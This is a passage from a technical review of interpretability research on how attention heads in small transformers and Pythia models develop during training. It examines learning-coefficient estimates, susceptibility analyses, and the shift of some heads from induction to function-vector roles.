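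Lau and colleagues report that too small a step size leads to underestimates, because the samples don't have time to spread out, and too large a step size leads to overestimates. For a loss of cw² with exact gradients and no localization, the estimate settles at 1/(2 − s), where s = ε × nβ × c. It is close to 1/2 when s is tiny, 1 when s is 1, and 10 when s is 1.9. When s is 2 or more, the samples never settle.

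In practice, researchers try many combinations of settings, look for a range where the estimates behave regularly, and check that the sampled loss has leveled off. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used this method to choose the same nβ of 30 but a γ of only 0.01. It discarded the first 2,500 of 4,000 steps, while Wang and colleagues discarded none. The two studies used different models, so their settings need not agree, but the sizes of their estimates can't be meaningfully compared.

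The sampling method has less theoretical support than the LLC itself. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that, in a small network, SGLD agreed with a slower standard sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. But because SGLD uses small batches, there is no guarantee that its estimates are right on average. Hitchcock and Hoogland add that the usual proofs that SGLD converges rely on assumptions that fail for deep linear networks. SGLD has performed well on these networks, and why it does is an open problem.

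The best independent evidence for LLC estimates in large language models comes from compression. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated LLCs for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters at many checkpoints. They then measured how much they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates tended to tolerate less compression. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is what the bit-counting account of λ predicts, and the compression test doesn't depend on SGLD. The test covered whole models, so it gives no direct evidence about the estimates for single heads.

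## What refined learning coefficients show about heads

Wang and colleagues estimated refined LLCs for every head in a small transformer, then used other methods to check what each head did. The model has two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. Its training text was part of the Pile, a large public collection that includes computer code. It trained for about 50,000 steps, each on 100 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens in total. In the paper's notation, 1:6 is head 6 of layer 1, with both numbers counted from zero.

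### Five stages of training

The model came from an earlier study. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC of the whole model throughout training and divided the run wherever the curve briefly leveled off. They then looked for changes in the model that fit the five resulting stages:

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
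|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model predicts from the current token alone (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common longer sequences and starts to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found as training converges |

Near the end of LM1, the model's predictions differed from the bigram statistics of the training text by only 0.3 nats. During LM2, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads began to write to and read from the same directions in the residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues report that this happened before attention patterns changed measurably, though previous-token attention was already rising slightly in some first-layer heads.

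LM4 covers roughly 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, close to the window of 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues gave for their small models. Aoyama and colleagues' formula would put the start of induction much earlier, at about step 1,400, but they fitted it to larger models.

The stage boundaries depend on how much one smooths the LLC curve, how far apart the checkpoints are, and how flat the curve must be to count as level. With these choices fixed, all five of Hoogland and colleagues' seeds went through LM1 to LM4. But Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way and report that some runs had no LM3, the only stage before convergence in which the LLC falls. LM3 is also hard to identify from its heads' behavior, because previous-token attention keeps rising through LM4.

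### Curves that start alike and separate

Early in training, the weight-refined LLC curves of the 16 heads look similar. They later separate, a process Wang and colleagues call differentiation. By the end, the induction heads and a head that matches brackets have low values, while heads that memorize many short sequences have high ones. This fits the bit-counting account of the LLC, since a rule such as "repeat what followed last time" takes less information to store than a long list of phrases.

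Wang and colleagues also claim that heads with the same role have curves of the same shape. Testing this requires identifying the roles independently of the curves. They used attention patterns to identify two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4), two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7) and a current-token head (0:5), which attends almost entirely to its own position. They classified the other 11 heads as multigram heads. A multigram is a common short sequence of tokens, with or without gaps.

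To see what each head did, they replaced its output with its average and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. Automatic rules then checked these tokens for patterns in a fixed order: induction, brackets and other paired expressions, sequences with gaps, and unbroken sequences. The last rule was easy to satisfy because a sequence only had to occur twice in the collection.

Each head's subtype was the pattern that explained the most tokens, even if that was only a small share. Heads 1:5 and 0:7 got the same label, although the rules matched 98% of the tokens for 1:5 to paired expressions and only 23% for 0:7. Manual inspection suggested that the rules had missed many cases for 0:7.

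The clusters came from k-means, an algorithm that sorts curves into a chosen number of groups so that each curve lies close to its group's average. Wang and colleagues joined each head's curve on ordinary text to its curve on code, then clustered each layer separately. They chose the number of groups by eye. The standard scores for judging clusters worked poorly, probably because each layer had only eight curves.

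Clustering the layer 1 heads into two groups separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads, and four clustering algorithms produced this same split. There are 28 ways to pick two heads out of eight, so the match is unlikely to be luck. Including the curves measured on code may have helped, since induction is especially useful there.

In layer 0, the clusters match the head types less closely. The paper's main text says that clusters and types coincide, but the appendix describes a first group containing the current-token head, both previous-token heads and one multigram head, 0:0. With three groups, either 0:5 or 0:0 split off, depending on the algorithm, so one group still mixed types.

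An earlier role may explain the odd position of 0:0. At step 8,500, this head spread its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text, and it only later became an ordinary multigram head. Because its type describes the end of training while its curve covers the whole run, a mismatch between the two can reveal an earlier role.

### How much of the match is built in?

The heads were classified without using the LLC, so the match between their types and the LLC results isn't circular. But "multigram head" is a category for heads that fit no other type, which makes agreement easier. The layer 1 result shows that induction heads develop differently from the other heads, but not that memorizing sequences produces a characteristic curve.

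Finer divisions would be better evidence for that. When the layer 1 heads are divided into four groups, the six multigram heads split into three pairs. One pair, 1:3 and 1:5, is the two heads in that layer that complete paired expressions. Random pairing would put these two together one time in five, so this match is weak evidence. The other two pairs didn't clearly match anything in the ablation results. Layer 1 heads with higher final values also tended to have memorized more multigrams, a relationship that doesn't depend on the clusters.

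The other training runs provide a stronger check, because Wang and colleagues applied the groups from the first run to them without fitting new ones. Most heads fell into the right group, but in one run a previous-token head was grouped with the current-token heads, and in another the current-token head did not stand out. The types recurred more reliably than the number of heads of each type, since two of the four runs produced two induction heads and the other two produced only one.

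### Two induction heads and computer code

On ordinary text, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, end training with nearly identical values. Wang and colleagues also estimated the values on code from GitHub. As they predicted, induction heads had higher values on code, where syntax and variable names repeat often, and multigram heads had lower ones. On code, the value for 1:6 was also clearly higher than the value for 1:7.

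This suggested that 1:6 had specialized in repeated patterns that are common in code. To check, the researchers ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. The examples for 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7. This supports a difference between the heads, but the examples are extreme cases, so they don't show how much the two heads' functions overlap on typical text.

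In the curves on code, 1:7 also appeared to form several thousand steps before 1:6, and ablation supported this more systematically. When the researchers removed either head, the remaining improvement in in-context learning coincided with the peak in the other head's curve. The ordinary in-context learning score combines the two heads and shows a single event.

Perhaps 1:6 learned patterns that 1:7 did not yet handle well, but the experiments don't test this. This model design doesn't require such a division, since two of the four runs had only one induction head.

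### Heads that come to serve other heads

A single head can learn a simple multigram, such as a sequence of three tokens with a gap. Nested brackets are harder. In "(a (b) c", the next closing bracket belongs to the first opening bracket, even though the second is nearer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model needed heads in both layers for such patterns, and that coordinating them would displace simpler multigrams the heads had already memorized.

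One test of this used an unusual data refinement, which replaced real text with the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer. The loss then measured how far the two-layer model's predictions were from the one-layer model's, so a head's refined learning coefficient reflects how much information it holds about patterns that one layer can handle.

Until about LM3, these curves resembled the ordinary ones. Then the values of the layer 0 multigram heads began to fall, while those of the layer 1 multigram heads kept rising until LM5, when they fell by less. The previous-token, current-token and induction heads also lost information of this kind. Their loss was easy to explain, because they had helped to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 and later took other roles. The decline in the layer 0 multigram heads was more surprising, since ablation assigned them the same type at both times.

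Their particular multigrams had changed, however. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words that the model's small vocabulary splits into several tokens, such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". It also helped predict "than" after "more". By the end of training, head 1:1 had taken over "than", and ablating 0:7 mostly affected brackets and similar pairs, as did ablating 1:5.

Similarly, head 0:0 at first predicted "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this instead, although it had played no visible part in it at step 8,500. Head 0:0 continued to predict "ago" only where it completes a word, as in "Santiago".

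To test whether 1:5 had come to depend on layer 0, the researchers used path patching, which changes the signal along one route through the model:

1. They ran the model with the outputs of the layer 0 multigram heads replaced by averages, and saved the output of 1:5.
2. They ran the intact model again but inserted the saved output of 1:5.

The second run therefore includes only the damage that passes through 1:5. On artificial sentences with nested parentheses, this damage began to raise the loss at about the time expected from the curves. On sentences without nesting, it raised the loss during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. So head 1:5 seems to use layer 0 mainly for nested parentheses.

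The weights changed at about the same time. Wang and colleagues measured K-composition, the dependence of a later head's keys on an earlier head's output, with the score

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is higher when the later head reads more from the directions that the earlier head writes to. The score between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during LM2 and rose again during LM4. The score between the layer 0 multigram heads and the induction heads fell during LM4. The researchers call the cooperating heads the multigram circuit.

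The LLC curves showed where and when to look for this role change, but the evidence that the layers cooperate comes mostly from a path patching experiment on one receiving head and one kind of artificial sentence. The composition scores are weaker evidence. The current-token head's scores with the layer 1 multigram heads also rose sharply toward the end of LM4, then dropped just as sharply, and the head's role is still unclear. Later studies instead track the heads of such models by measuring how they respond to small changes in the data.

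### Comparison with simpler measures

Wang and colleagues also tested whether standard measures would have shown the same things. One of these, the Hessian trace, adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. For the whole model, it marked the LM1–LM2 and LM3–LM4 boundaries but did not separate LM2 from LM3. It also kept rising after LM4, when the LLC had mostly stopped. For single heads, it clearly distinguished the current-token head, but the curve for induction head 1:6 could easily be mistaken for that of a multigram head. On code, the trace estimates were too noisy to interpret.

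They also tried to estimate the Hessian's rank, which counts the directions with nonzero curvature. They call this test inconclusive because the result depended heavily on the cutoff for "nonzero". The appendix's opening claim that the LLC "consistently outperforms" the Hessian measures is therefore too strong. Some of the Hessian measures' failures may come from poor estimates rather than the measures themselves.

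Ablation curves also showed when the previous-token heads and induction head 1:7 developed. They showed more clearly than the LLC that head 0:0 was unusual early in training, but they were worse at distinguishing 1:6. The most informative kind of ablation replaced a head's output with its output on a different text. At the end of training, this test ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the LLC did and took less computation, so the LLC adds little for ranking heads in a finished model of this kind. The LLC was more useful for the shapes of its curves over training and for comparing kinds of text.

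### Two heads that divide up the numbers

Sorting is simple enough that researchers can read a head's role from its weights. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads and no MLP to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. A head can do this by attending from the number just written to the next larger one in the list and copying it.

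The model learned to sort within a few hundred steps. At first, the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. At around step 1,000, the LLC began to fall and the heads divided the numbers between them, each copying only certain blocks of neighboring numbers. Urdshals and Urdshals regard this as a simpler solution because each head covers fewer numbers. The heads still divided the numbers, though less cleanly, when training did not penalize large weights.

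It isn't clear that the division itself caused the LLC to fall. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* (2024), an earlier post by the same researchers, reported a smaller fall in a model with only one head, where no division is possible. When they added noise to the training data, the heads did not divide the numbers and the LLC did not fall, which supports a link. But across their models, the size of the fall was not proportional to how cleanly the heads specialized. The researchers say they have no conclusive evidence that the division caused the fall.

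The division also depended on the gaps between neighboring numbers in the sorted lists. If the list contains 12 and 15 and the current number is 10, the head must attend to 12 more than to 15. How much more depends on how steeply its attention scores fall from one number to the next. Smaller blocks allow a steeper fall, and models trained on lists with smaller gaps did learn smaller blocks.

When the average gap was 2.2 instead of the usual 4.7, the two heads first divided the numbers between them, but one head's blocks then shrank until they vanished. That head switched to copy suppression, lowering the logits of the numbers it attended to, while the other head copied the whole range. Removing the suppression head afterwards left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only slightly.

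This role change went in only one direction. With further training on lists with small gaps, a model whose heads had divided the numbers among themselves also developed copy suppression. A model with copy suppression kept it when trained further on ordinary lists. The final roles therefore depended on the order of the training data as well as its content. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the suppression solution is harder to leave because its LLC is lower, and that there is no gradual path back to dividing the numbers.

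With three or four heads, two heads still divided the numbers between them, and each additional head copied or suppressed numbers across the whole range.

### A test on Pythia 1B

Most LLC estimates for larger language models cover the whole network, as in the compression tests by Urdshals and colleagues. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied the 128 heads and 16 MLPs of Pythia 1B separately, at all 154 checkpoints. The task was to close nested brackets of four kinds. The fully trained model gave the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time, and most of its errors were opening brackets, which the rules often allowed at that point.

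They first identified a circuit of 26 components using only interventions. As a check, they removed the directions in which these components appeared to store the open brackets. This reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions had little effect.

They then compared each component's LLC estimate, which describes the shape of the loss around its weights, with the effect of ablating it. At the end of training, the two measures ranked the 144 components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On ordinary text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. The agreement therefore depends heavily on the data, although they had not identified the circuit on such text.

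Ji and colleagues followed two measures through training. The first is curvature, the average effect on the predictions of small random changes to a component's weights. The second counts the directions in which the component's weights can't move far without changing the predictions, which is closer in spirit to the LLC. This table gives the median correlation between changes in each measure and changes in the ablation effect from one checkpoint to the next:

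| Measure | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | Other 118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The curvature result is weaker than it looks, because a component's curvature followed the typical component's ablation curve almost as well (0.50) as its own. Most of the rise and fall was common to the whole model, and the median correlation between two components' curvature curves was 0.91. In a model of this size, a head's curve may therefore reveal little about its role until one subtracts the general trend.

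The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the circuit's growth. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components became more important by having larger effects along already constrained directions, which doesn't add to the count. This matters for using the LLC to detect when a circuit forms.

The study also raises doubts about SGLD, the usual sampling method. In Pythia 1B, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions, so the estimates didn't describe the immediate surroundings of the trained weights. They still carried some information, since they correlated with the model's ability to track the distance to the last unclosed bracket (0.46), which none of the local measures did.

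In that experiment, a weight with no effect on the loss would drift by about 0.06 during a sampling run. Wang and colleagues' settings allow a drift of about 0.07. Their model is narrower, and narrower models usually have larger weights, so the drift is probably less serious there, but its effect may not be small.

Ji and colleagues found that, within the region where predictions stayed nearly the same, curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate and higher-order terms contributed about 0.03%. In theory, the LLC's advantage over the Hessian comes from these higher-order terms, so the local estimates in this model show little evidence of that advantage.

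Curves for single heads also did not show functions that heads share. In Pythia 1B, ablating all eight first-layer heads together did far more damage than the eight separate ablations combined. Changes in the heads' total curvature correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03).

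## Following heads by their response to changes in the data

Susceptibility gives a head a separate value for every token in every context, whereas a refined LLC gives it one value for a whole dataset. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, took the idea from physics, where susceptibility measures how strongly a material magnetizes in response to a weak magnetic field. For a head, it measures how strongly a quantity tied to that head responds to a small change in the mix of text.

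### A small shift in the data

Let q be the distribution of ordinary training text and q′ another distribution, such as computer code. Mixing in a small share h of code gives

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

For a given head, φ(w) is the rise in loss on ordinary text when the head's weights move from their trained values to w and all other weights stay fixed. Researchers average φ over weights sampled near the trained ones, as they do for the LLC. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which this average changes as code enters the mix:

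χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

Nobody has to retrain the model or draw new samples to find χ. Adding code changes the loss at w from L(w) to L(w) + h[L′(w) − L(w)], where L′ is the loss on code. The sampler favors weights with a low loss, so weights that do worse on code than on ordinary text become slightly less likely. If those weights also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. Working this out gives

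χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where Cov is the covariance over the original samples. Replacing L′ with the loss ℓ on a single token gives that token's susceptibility, −Cov(φ, ℓ − L). Averaging these values over the tokens of a dataset gives the susceptibility to the dataset.

The susceptibility χ approximates, up to a constant factor, how fast the head's refined LLC changes as the data shift. Estimating a data-refined LLC requires new samples for each kind of text, whereas one set of samples gives susceptibilities for any number of tokens. Researchers can then average these values over the tokens that fit any pattern, such as repeated word pairs or closing brackets.

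### What the sign means

Suppose head A copies repeated names and head B completes stock phrases. The following invented numbers show what happens when three samples disturb head A's weights:

| Sample | Rise in overall loss | Rise on a repeated name | Rise on a stock phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

On the repeated name, ℓ − L rises by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. It rises along with the overall loss, so the covariance is positive and χ is negative. On the stock phrase, ℓ − L falls by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so χ is positive. If head B behaves the opposite way, the four values are:

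| | Repeated name | Stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | −0.013 | +0.007 |
| Head B | +0.007 | −0.013 |

Baker and colleagues call a negative value "expression", meaning that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value "suppression", meaning that the head works against the token. The term "suppression" is too strong, because Head A has a positive value for the stock phrase without having any effect on it. The value is positive only because the phrase is harmed less than the average token. A head that worked against the phrase would also have a positive value, but a larger one.

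Their comparison with direct effects on the logits is another reason for caution. They expected heads with positive values for a token to tend to lower its logit, but found no clear relationship. This kind of suppression therefore differs from that of the suppression heads in Dahiya and Blondin's study.

### Separating heads in a small model

Baker and colleagues used the two-layer, 16-head model in which Wang and colleagues had identified the head types. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and made a table for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each head. They used principal component analysis to find the main ways the columns vary together.

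The first component (PC1) was nearly the same for every head. It explained 95% of the variation in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1. Its values were broadly positive for word endings, repeated pairs and closing brackets, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because the model had learned to divide text into words.

Part of this shared pattern may come from the estimator, which averages φ over samples in which only the head's weights vary, but averages ℓ − L over samples in which all the model's weights vary. Whichever head is being studied, this mismatch adds a positive amount for any token whose prediction worsens unusually much when the whole model is disturbed. Word endings and repeats are often easy to predict, so their predictions can get much worse. Their high values may therefore be weak evidence of what individual heads do.

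The second component (PC2) explained only 1.8% of the variation in layer 0 and 0.4% in layer 1, but it matched the known head types. It separated the two previous-token heads and the current-token head from the other five heads in layer 0, and the two induction heads from the six multigram heads in layer 1. In the data, it contrasted repeated pairs with word endings. PC2 also picked out the heads of the induction circuit in three more models trained with different seeds, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

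The separation is relative, however. On patent text, the values of induction head 1:6 shifted in the positive direction for repeated pairs, though less than those of the multigram heads. Someone going by the sign alone might conclude that this induction head suppresses induction.

The third component was less clear. It included three heads that ablation had linked to closing brackets, but also head 1:4, whose role in brackets is uncertain.

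The measure for a given token also depends on its context. For head 0:0, the token "to" had positive values as an ordinary word and negative values inside LaTeX commands. For head 1:7, a slash had positive values in web addresses and negative values in expressions such as "saving/committing".

Baker and colleagues found negligible correlation between susceptibility and the effect of ablation in the examples they plotted, which covered two heads and two datasets. They take this to mean that susceptibility adds new information. Noise would also give a low correlation, so the better evidence is that PC2 matches head types identified by other methods.

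They also analyzed each head's susceptibility to whole datasets across 29 checkpoints. This analysis again separated the induction heads from the multigram heads in layer 1, but it put the main previous-token head and the induction heads on different components. The result supports the distinction between head types more strongly than the idea that the method finds the induction circuit as a unit.

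### Token patterns across checkpoints

*Embryology of a Language Model* follows the same model through training. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, which form a point in 16-dimensional space. The paper plots 260,000 of these points at each of four checkpoints using UMAP, which tries to keep neighboring points close together in a low-dimensional picture. Each head responds similarly to tokens whose points lie close together.

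The component that all heads share made the picture long and thin at every checkpoint. At step 900, different kinds of tokens were largely mixed. By step 9,000, word starts had moved toward one end and word endings toward the other, but the rest was still disordered. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads formed, the shape became thicker and repeated pairs separated from word endings across its width.

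Averaging the responses for each head and pattern gives a finer timeline. The average responses to repeated pairs stay small until about step 2,000, then grow slowly at first and rapidly from some point before step 10,000. K-composition between the previous-token and induction heads also starts to rise at around step 2,000, but most of the rise in prefix matching, the usual test for induction, comes after step 8,500. The heads' responses to repeated pairs therefore start to change well before the heads pass this test.

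The study also found a "spacing fin" that earlier work on this model had missed. Spaces that follow other spaces formed a separate cluster by step 9,000, which later rejoined the main body as the fin. Tokens preceded by longer runs of spaces tended to lie further out along it. The researchers suggest that the model has developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread across many heads.

Counting is one possible explanation, but the heads' responses could also change gradually because a longer run of spaces makes another space more likely. The study gives no mechanism. According to the study, the tokenizer probably makes the fin more prominent because it often treats spaces as separate tokens.

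### What holds without the picture

UMAP can distort distances and create false clusters, so the study repeated the projection with a wide range of settings and dismissed anything that did not appear every time. It also checked some of the claims using the original values:

| Claim | Evidence apart from UMAP |
|---|---|
| One pattern dominates | PC1 explains 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and 95.2% at the end |
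| Repeated pairs separate as induction heads form | PC2's share of the variation among these tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500 |
| Heads respond differently to longer runs of spaces | Each head's average value changes with the number of preceding spaces |
| Development is similar across seeds | Average curves for each pattern have similar shapes |

The induction result doesn't depend on UMAP, and the averages are evidence of a response to runs of spaces. But the fin does not appear as a separate shape in a plot of the first three principal components. The detachment and reattachment of the spacing cluster are weaker evidence still, because they are features of the UMAP plot and did not recur in every seed.

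The four checkpoints were chosen to match stage boundaries already known from the LLC, so the pictures are not independent evidence that training falls into those stages. Combining the two layers also made PC2 harder to interpret. It was broadly positive for layer 0 and negative for layer 1, and the induction heads stood out only as the least negative in layer 1.

Across the four seeds, the same kinds of tokens ended up in similar parts of the picture, and every model had a spacing fin. The cluster of spaces broke away during training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. The heads doing induction also varied: 1:6 and 1:7 in the first seed, 1:0 in the second, 1:6 in the third, and 1:1 and 1:3 in the fourth. The models as a whole responded to different patterns in similar ways, though which head had which role varied. All four models have the same design and training text, so comparing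 them doesn't test how much of this similarity would remain if either changed.

### Changing what the model trains on

*Patterning* provides a causal test by changing how much certain tokens count in the training loss. These tokens had strongly negative PC2 values and included many repeated pairs. The study trained four new models at each of four loss weights: 0, 1 (ordinary training), 2 and 4.

At a weight of zero, induction heads almost completely failed to form. At weights of two and four, they formed earlier than usual and ended with higher prefix-matching scores. Models with ordinary weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. The prefix-matching test doesn't use susceptibilities, so this is good evidence that PC2 identifies text that induction heads need in order to form.

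This doesn't show that susceptibilities are needed to find such text, because Şahin and colleagues largely prevented copying with a much simpler rule that removed repeated pairs from the loss. Susceptibilities would have a clearer advantage if researchers could use them to find data that control a role nobody yet knows how to describe.

A second experiment shows why the theory may not predict large changes well. Susceptibility describes the effect of a tiny shift in the data, and this experiment made larger ones. Small transformers had to recognize correctly nested parentheses, but their training data also allowed a simpler rule, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The researchers used susceptibilities to choose extra examples that should raise the LLC of one solution or the other. When they tried to raise the LLC of nesting, all 100 retrained models learned to count.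 When they tried to raise the LLC of counting, more models learned nesting, but not for the predicted reason, because the extra examples had lowered the LLC, especially for nesting.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a related objection. Susceptibilities come from weights sampled around one checkpoint, not from continuing to train the model, so they don't show whether repeated training would produce the same response. The retraining experiment partly addresses this objection for induction, but most other patterns lack comparable evidence.

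### Larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the fully trained Pythia 14M, using 780,000 tokens in context. They linked each token to the 45 tokens that drew the most similar responses from the heads. They then used these links, rather than UMAP, to search for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

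This produced 510 clusters. Some separated different uses of one token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for formatting. Others grouped different tokens with the same use, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their tokens.

Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many parts, each active only occasionally. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. The features came from the larger Pythia 70M because none were available for the 14M model, so the comparison may understate or overstate the agreement.

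The original clusters remained more tightly linked than random groups when the researchers used susceptibilities from models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. But a new search for clusters in the larger models found only 241 to 358. The larger models may respond to more overlapping patterns, or the sampling may be noisier. Noisy sampling is a serious concern because Ji and colleagues found that standard sampling in Pythia 1B moves weights far enough to change the model's predictions, although Gordon and colleagues used an adaptive sampler rather than the standard one.

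These results extend the method to larger models, but only to finished ones, and they group tokens rather than identify the roles of individual heads. Cost is one obstacle to following individual heads through training. Baker and colleagues report spending about $5,000 to measure all 384 heads of Pythia 1.4B at a single checkpoint. At that rate, measuring all 154 public checkpoints would cost about $770,000, although 20 well-spaced ones would cost about $100,000.

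## Heads that change from one role to another

A head changes roles when it gives up one role and takes another. The layer 0 multigram heads that moved from simple phrases to brackets come close to this, and Xu found dominant induction heads in larger models that later lose the induction pattern. But a role is only the result of a test at one checkpoint. If a head gets a different result later, there are three possible reasons:

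- The head's own weights have changed, so it attends to different tokens or writes something different.
- Its weights are much the same, but earlier parts of the model now send it different inputs.
- The head works as before, and only the test result has changed, for example because the test covers too few prompts.

A head's prefix-matching score can change even if only its inputs change. Şahin and colleagues took a model with random weights and replaced one early layer's output with what that layer produced after 5,000 steps of training, when it contained previous-token heads. The highest prefix-matching score among heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although those heads' weights were still random.

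*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in trained heads. Some of the models in the study start with four layers and grow by duplicating blocks of layers. The average prefix-matching score of the top heads fell right after the early duplications, although copying a layer changes no weights, and recovered with further training. Another model runs the same eight layers twice for every token. The researchers scored each head separately on each pass, because the same weights can have different roles on the two passes.

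### From induction to function vectors

The best-known possible example of heads changing roles comes from Yin and Steinhardt. They compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2.

The FV score measures how much the correct answer's probability rises when a head's output on a prompt with shuffled answers is replaced with its average output on intact prompts. Suppose a prompt pairs countries with the wrong capitals and ends with "Egypt". If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.04 to 0.10, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this over 100 prompts for each of 37 tasks.

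The induction score measures where a head attends in random text, while the FV score measures what its output does in a meaningful prompt. A head can score high on both, so losing one role and gaining the other are separate events.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. Zero overlap is weak evidence in the smallest models, because the top 2% of Pythia 70M's 48 heads is a single head. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so an overlap of 5–15% means that one to three heads are in the top 2% on both scores, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

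The top-ranked heads of each type are distinct, but the two scores are correlated. In most models, the FV heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high for FV score.

Yin and Steinhardt traced the top heads through eight checkpoints of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000, and function vector (FV) scores rose slowly from around step 16,000 until the end of training. Some of the final FV heads had early induction scores as high as those of the final induction heads, but these scores fell as their FV scores grew. None of the final induction heads had a high FV score at any checkpoint.

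The paper describes these former induction heads as "many" in one place and "some" in another, without giving a count. The evidence that heads never change from FV to induction is also limited. Induction develops first, so a head could only make that change by taking up induction later than most induction heads do. A brief change could fall between the eight checkpoints, and a head that passed through both roles and then lost them would not be on either final list. The scores also can't show whether the heads' own weights changed or their inputs did.

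### Does induction help FV heads form?

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a simple mechanism that gives a head a starting point for the more complex function vector (FV) mechanism, which then replaces it because it is better at few-shot tasks. The order of events during training fits this conjecture, as does the position of FV heads in slightly deeper layers than induction heads. But the conjecture doesn't explain why some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training.

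They also consider the possibility that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because the head divides its attention among more patterns, even though it still performs induction.

Yin and Steinhardt's evidence against this alternative comes from ablations. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in each finished model and tested it on 19 few-shot tasks, none of which they had used to choose the heads. Because induction heads and FV heads are correlated, they also ran a version in which they spared the top 2% of one type when removing the other.

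With these exclusions, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still did serious damage, and the gap grew with model size. Yin and Steinhardt argue that if FV heads worked by combining induction with something else, removing FV heads that do little induction should have done less damage.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because many of the "pure" FV heads could still do some induction. A typical FV head is at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so sparing only the top 2% of induction heads leaves most FV heads eligible for removal.

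The selection method also favors FV heads in this comparison. Researchers choose FV heads by their effect on few-shot answers but induction heads by their attention pattern on random tokens, which may account for some of the difference in damage. Kapl and colleagues found the same contrast again in all three models of their 3-billion-parameter comparison.

Ablating heads in a fully trained model can't show which heads the model needed earlier in training. Induction heads could have been essential for function vector (FV) heads to form, then become dispensable.

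Şahin and colleagues tested this more directly by removing most of the incentive to copy during training. In their modified model, only one head exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 during training, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. FV heads still formed, and removing them hurt few-shot tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. FV heads can therefore form without a strong set of induction heads. The modified model could still repeat random sequences about a third as accurately as the ordinary one, so weak induction may have helped.

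In the growing models of Kapl and colleagues, every final head descends from a head in the first four layers. In their largest growing model, ten of the 12 strongest final induction heads descend from two heads that already did induction before the first duplication. Six of the 12 strongest FV heads descend from two different heads. If early induction heads usually turned into FV heads, we would expect the two groups to share more ancestors. But the ancestors of the FV heads may have done some induction too, and this is one training run of an unusual design.

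There is good evidence that some heads go from high induction scores to high FV scores, but much weaker evidence that induction prepares them for the later role.

### Old heads in a new strategy

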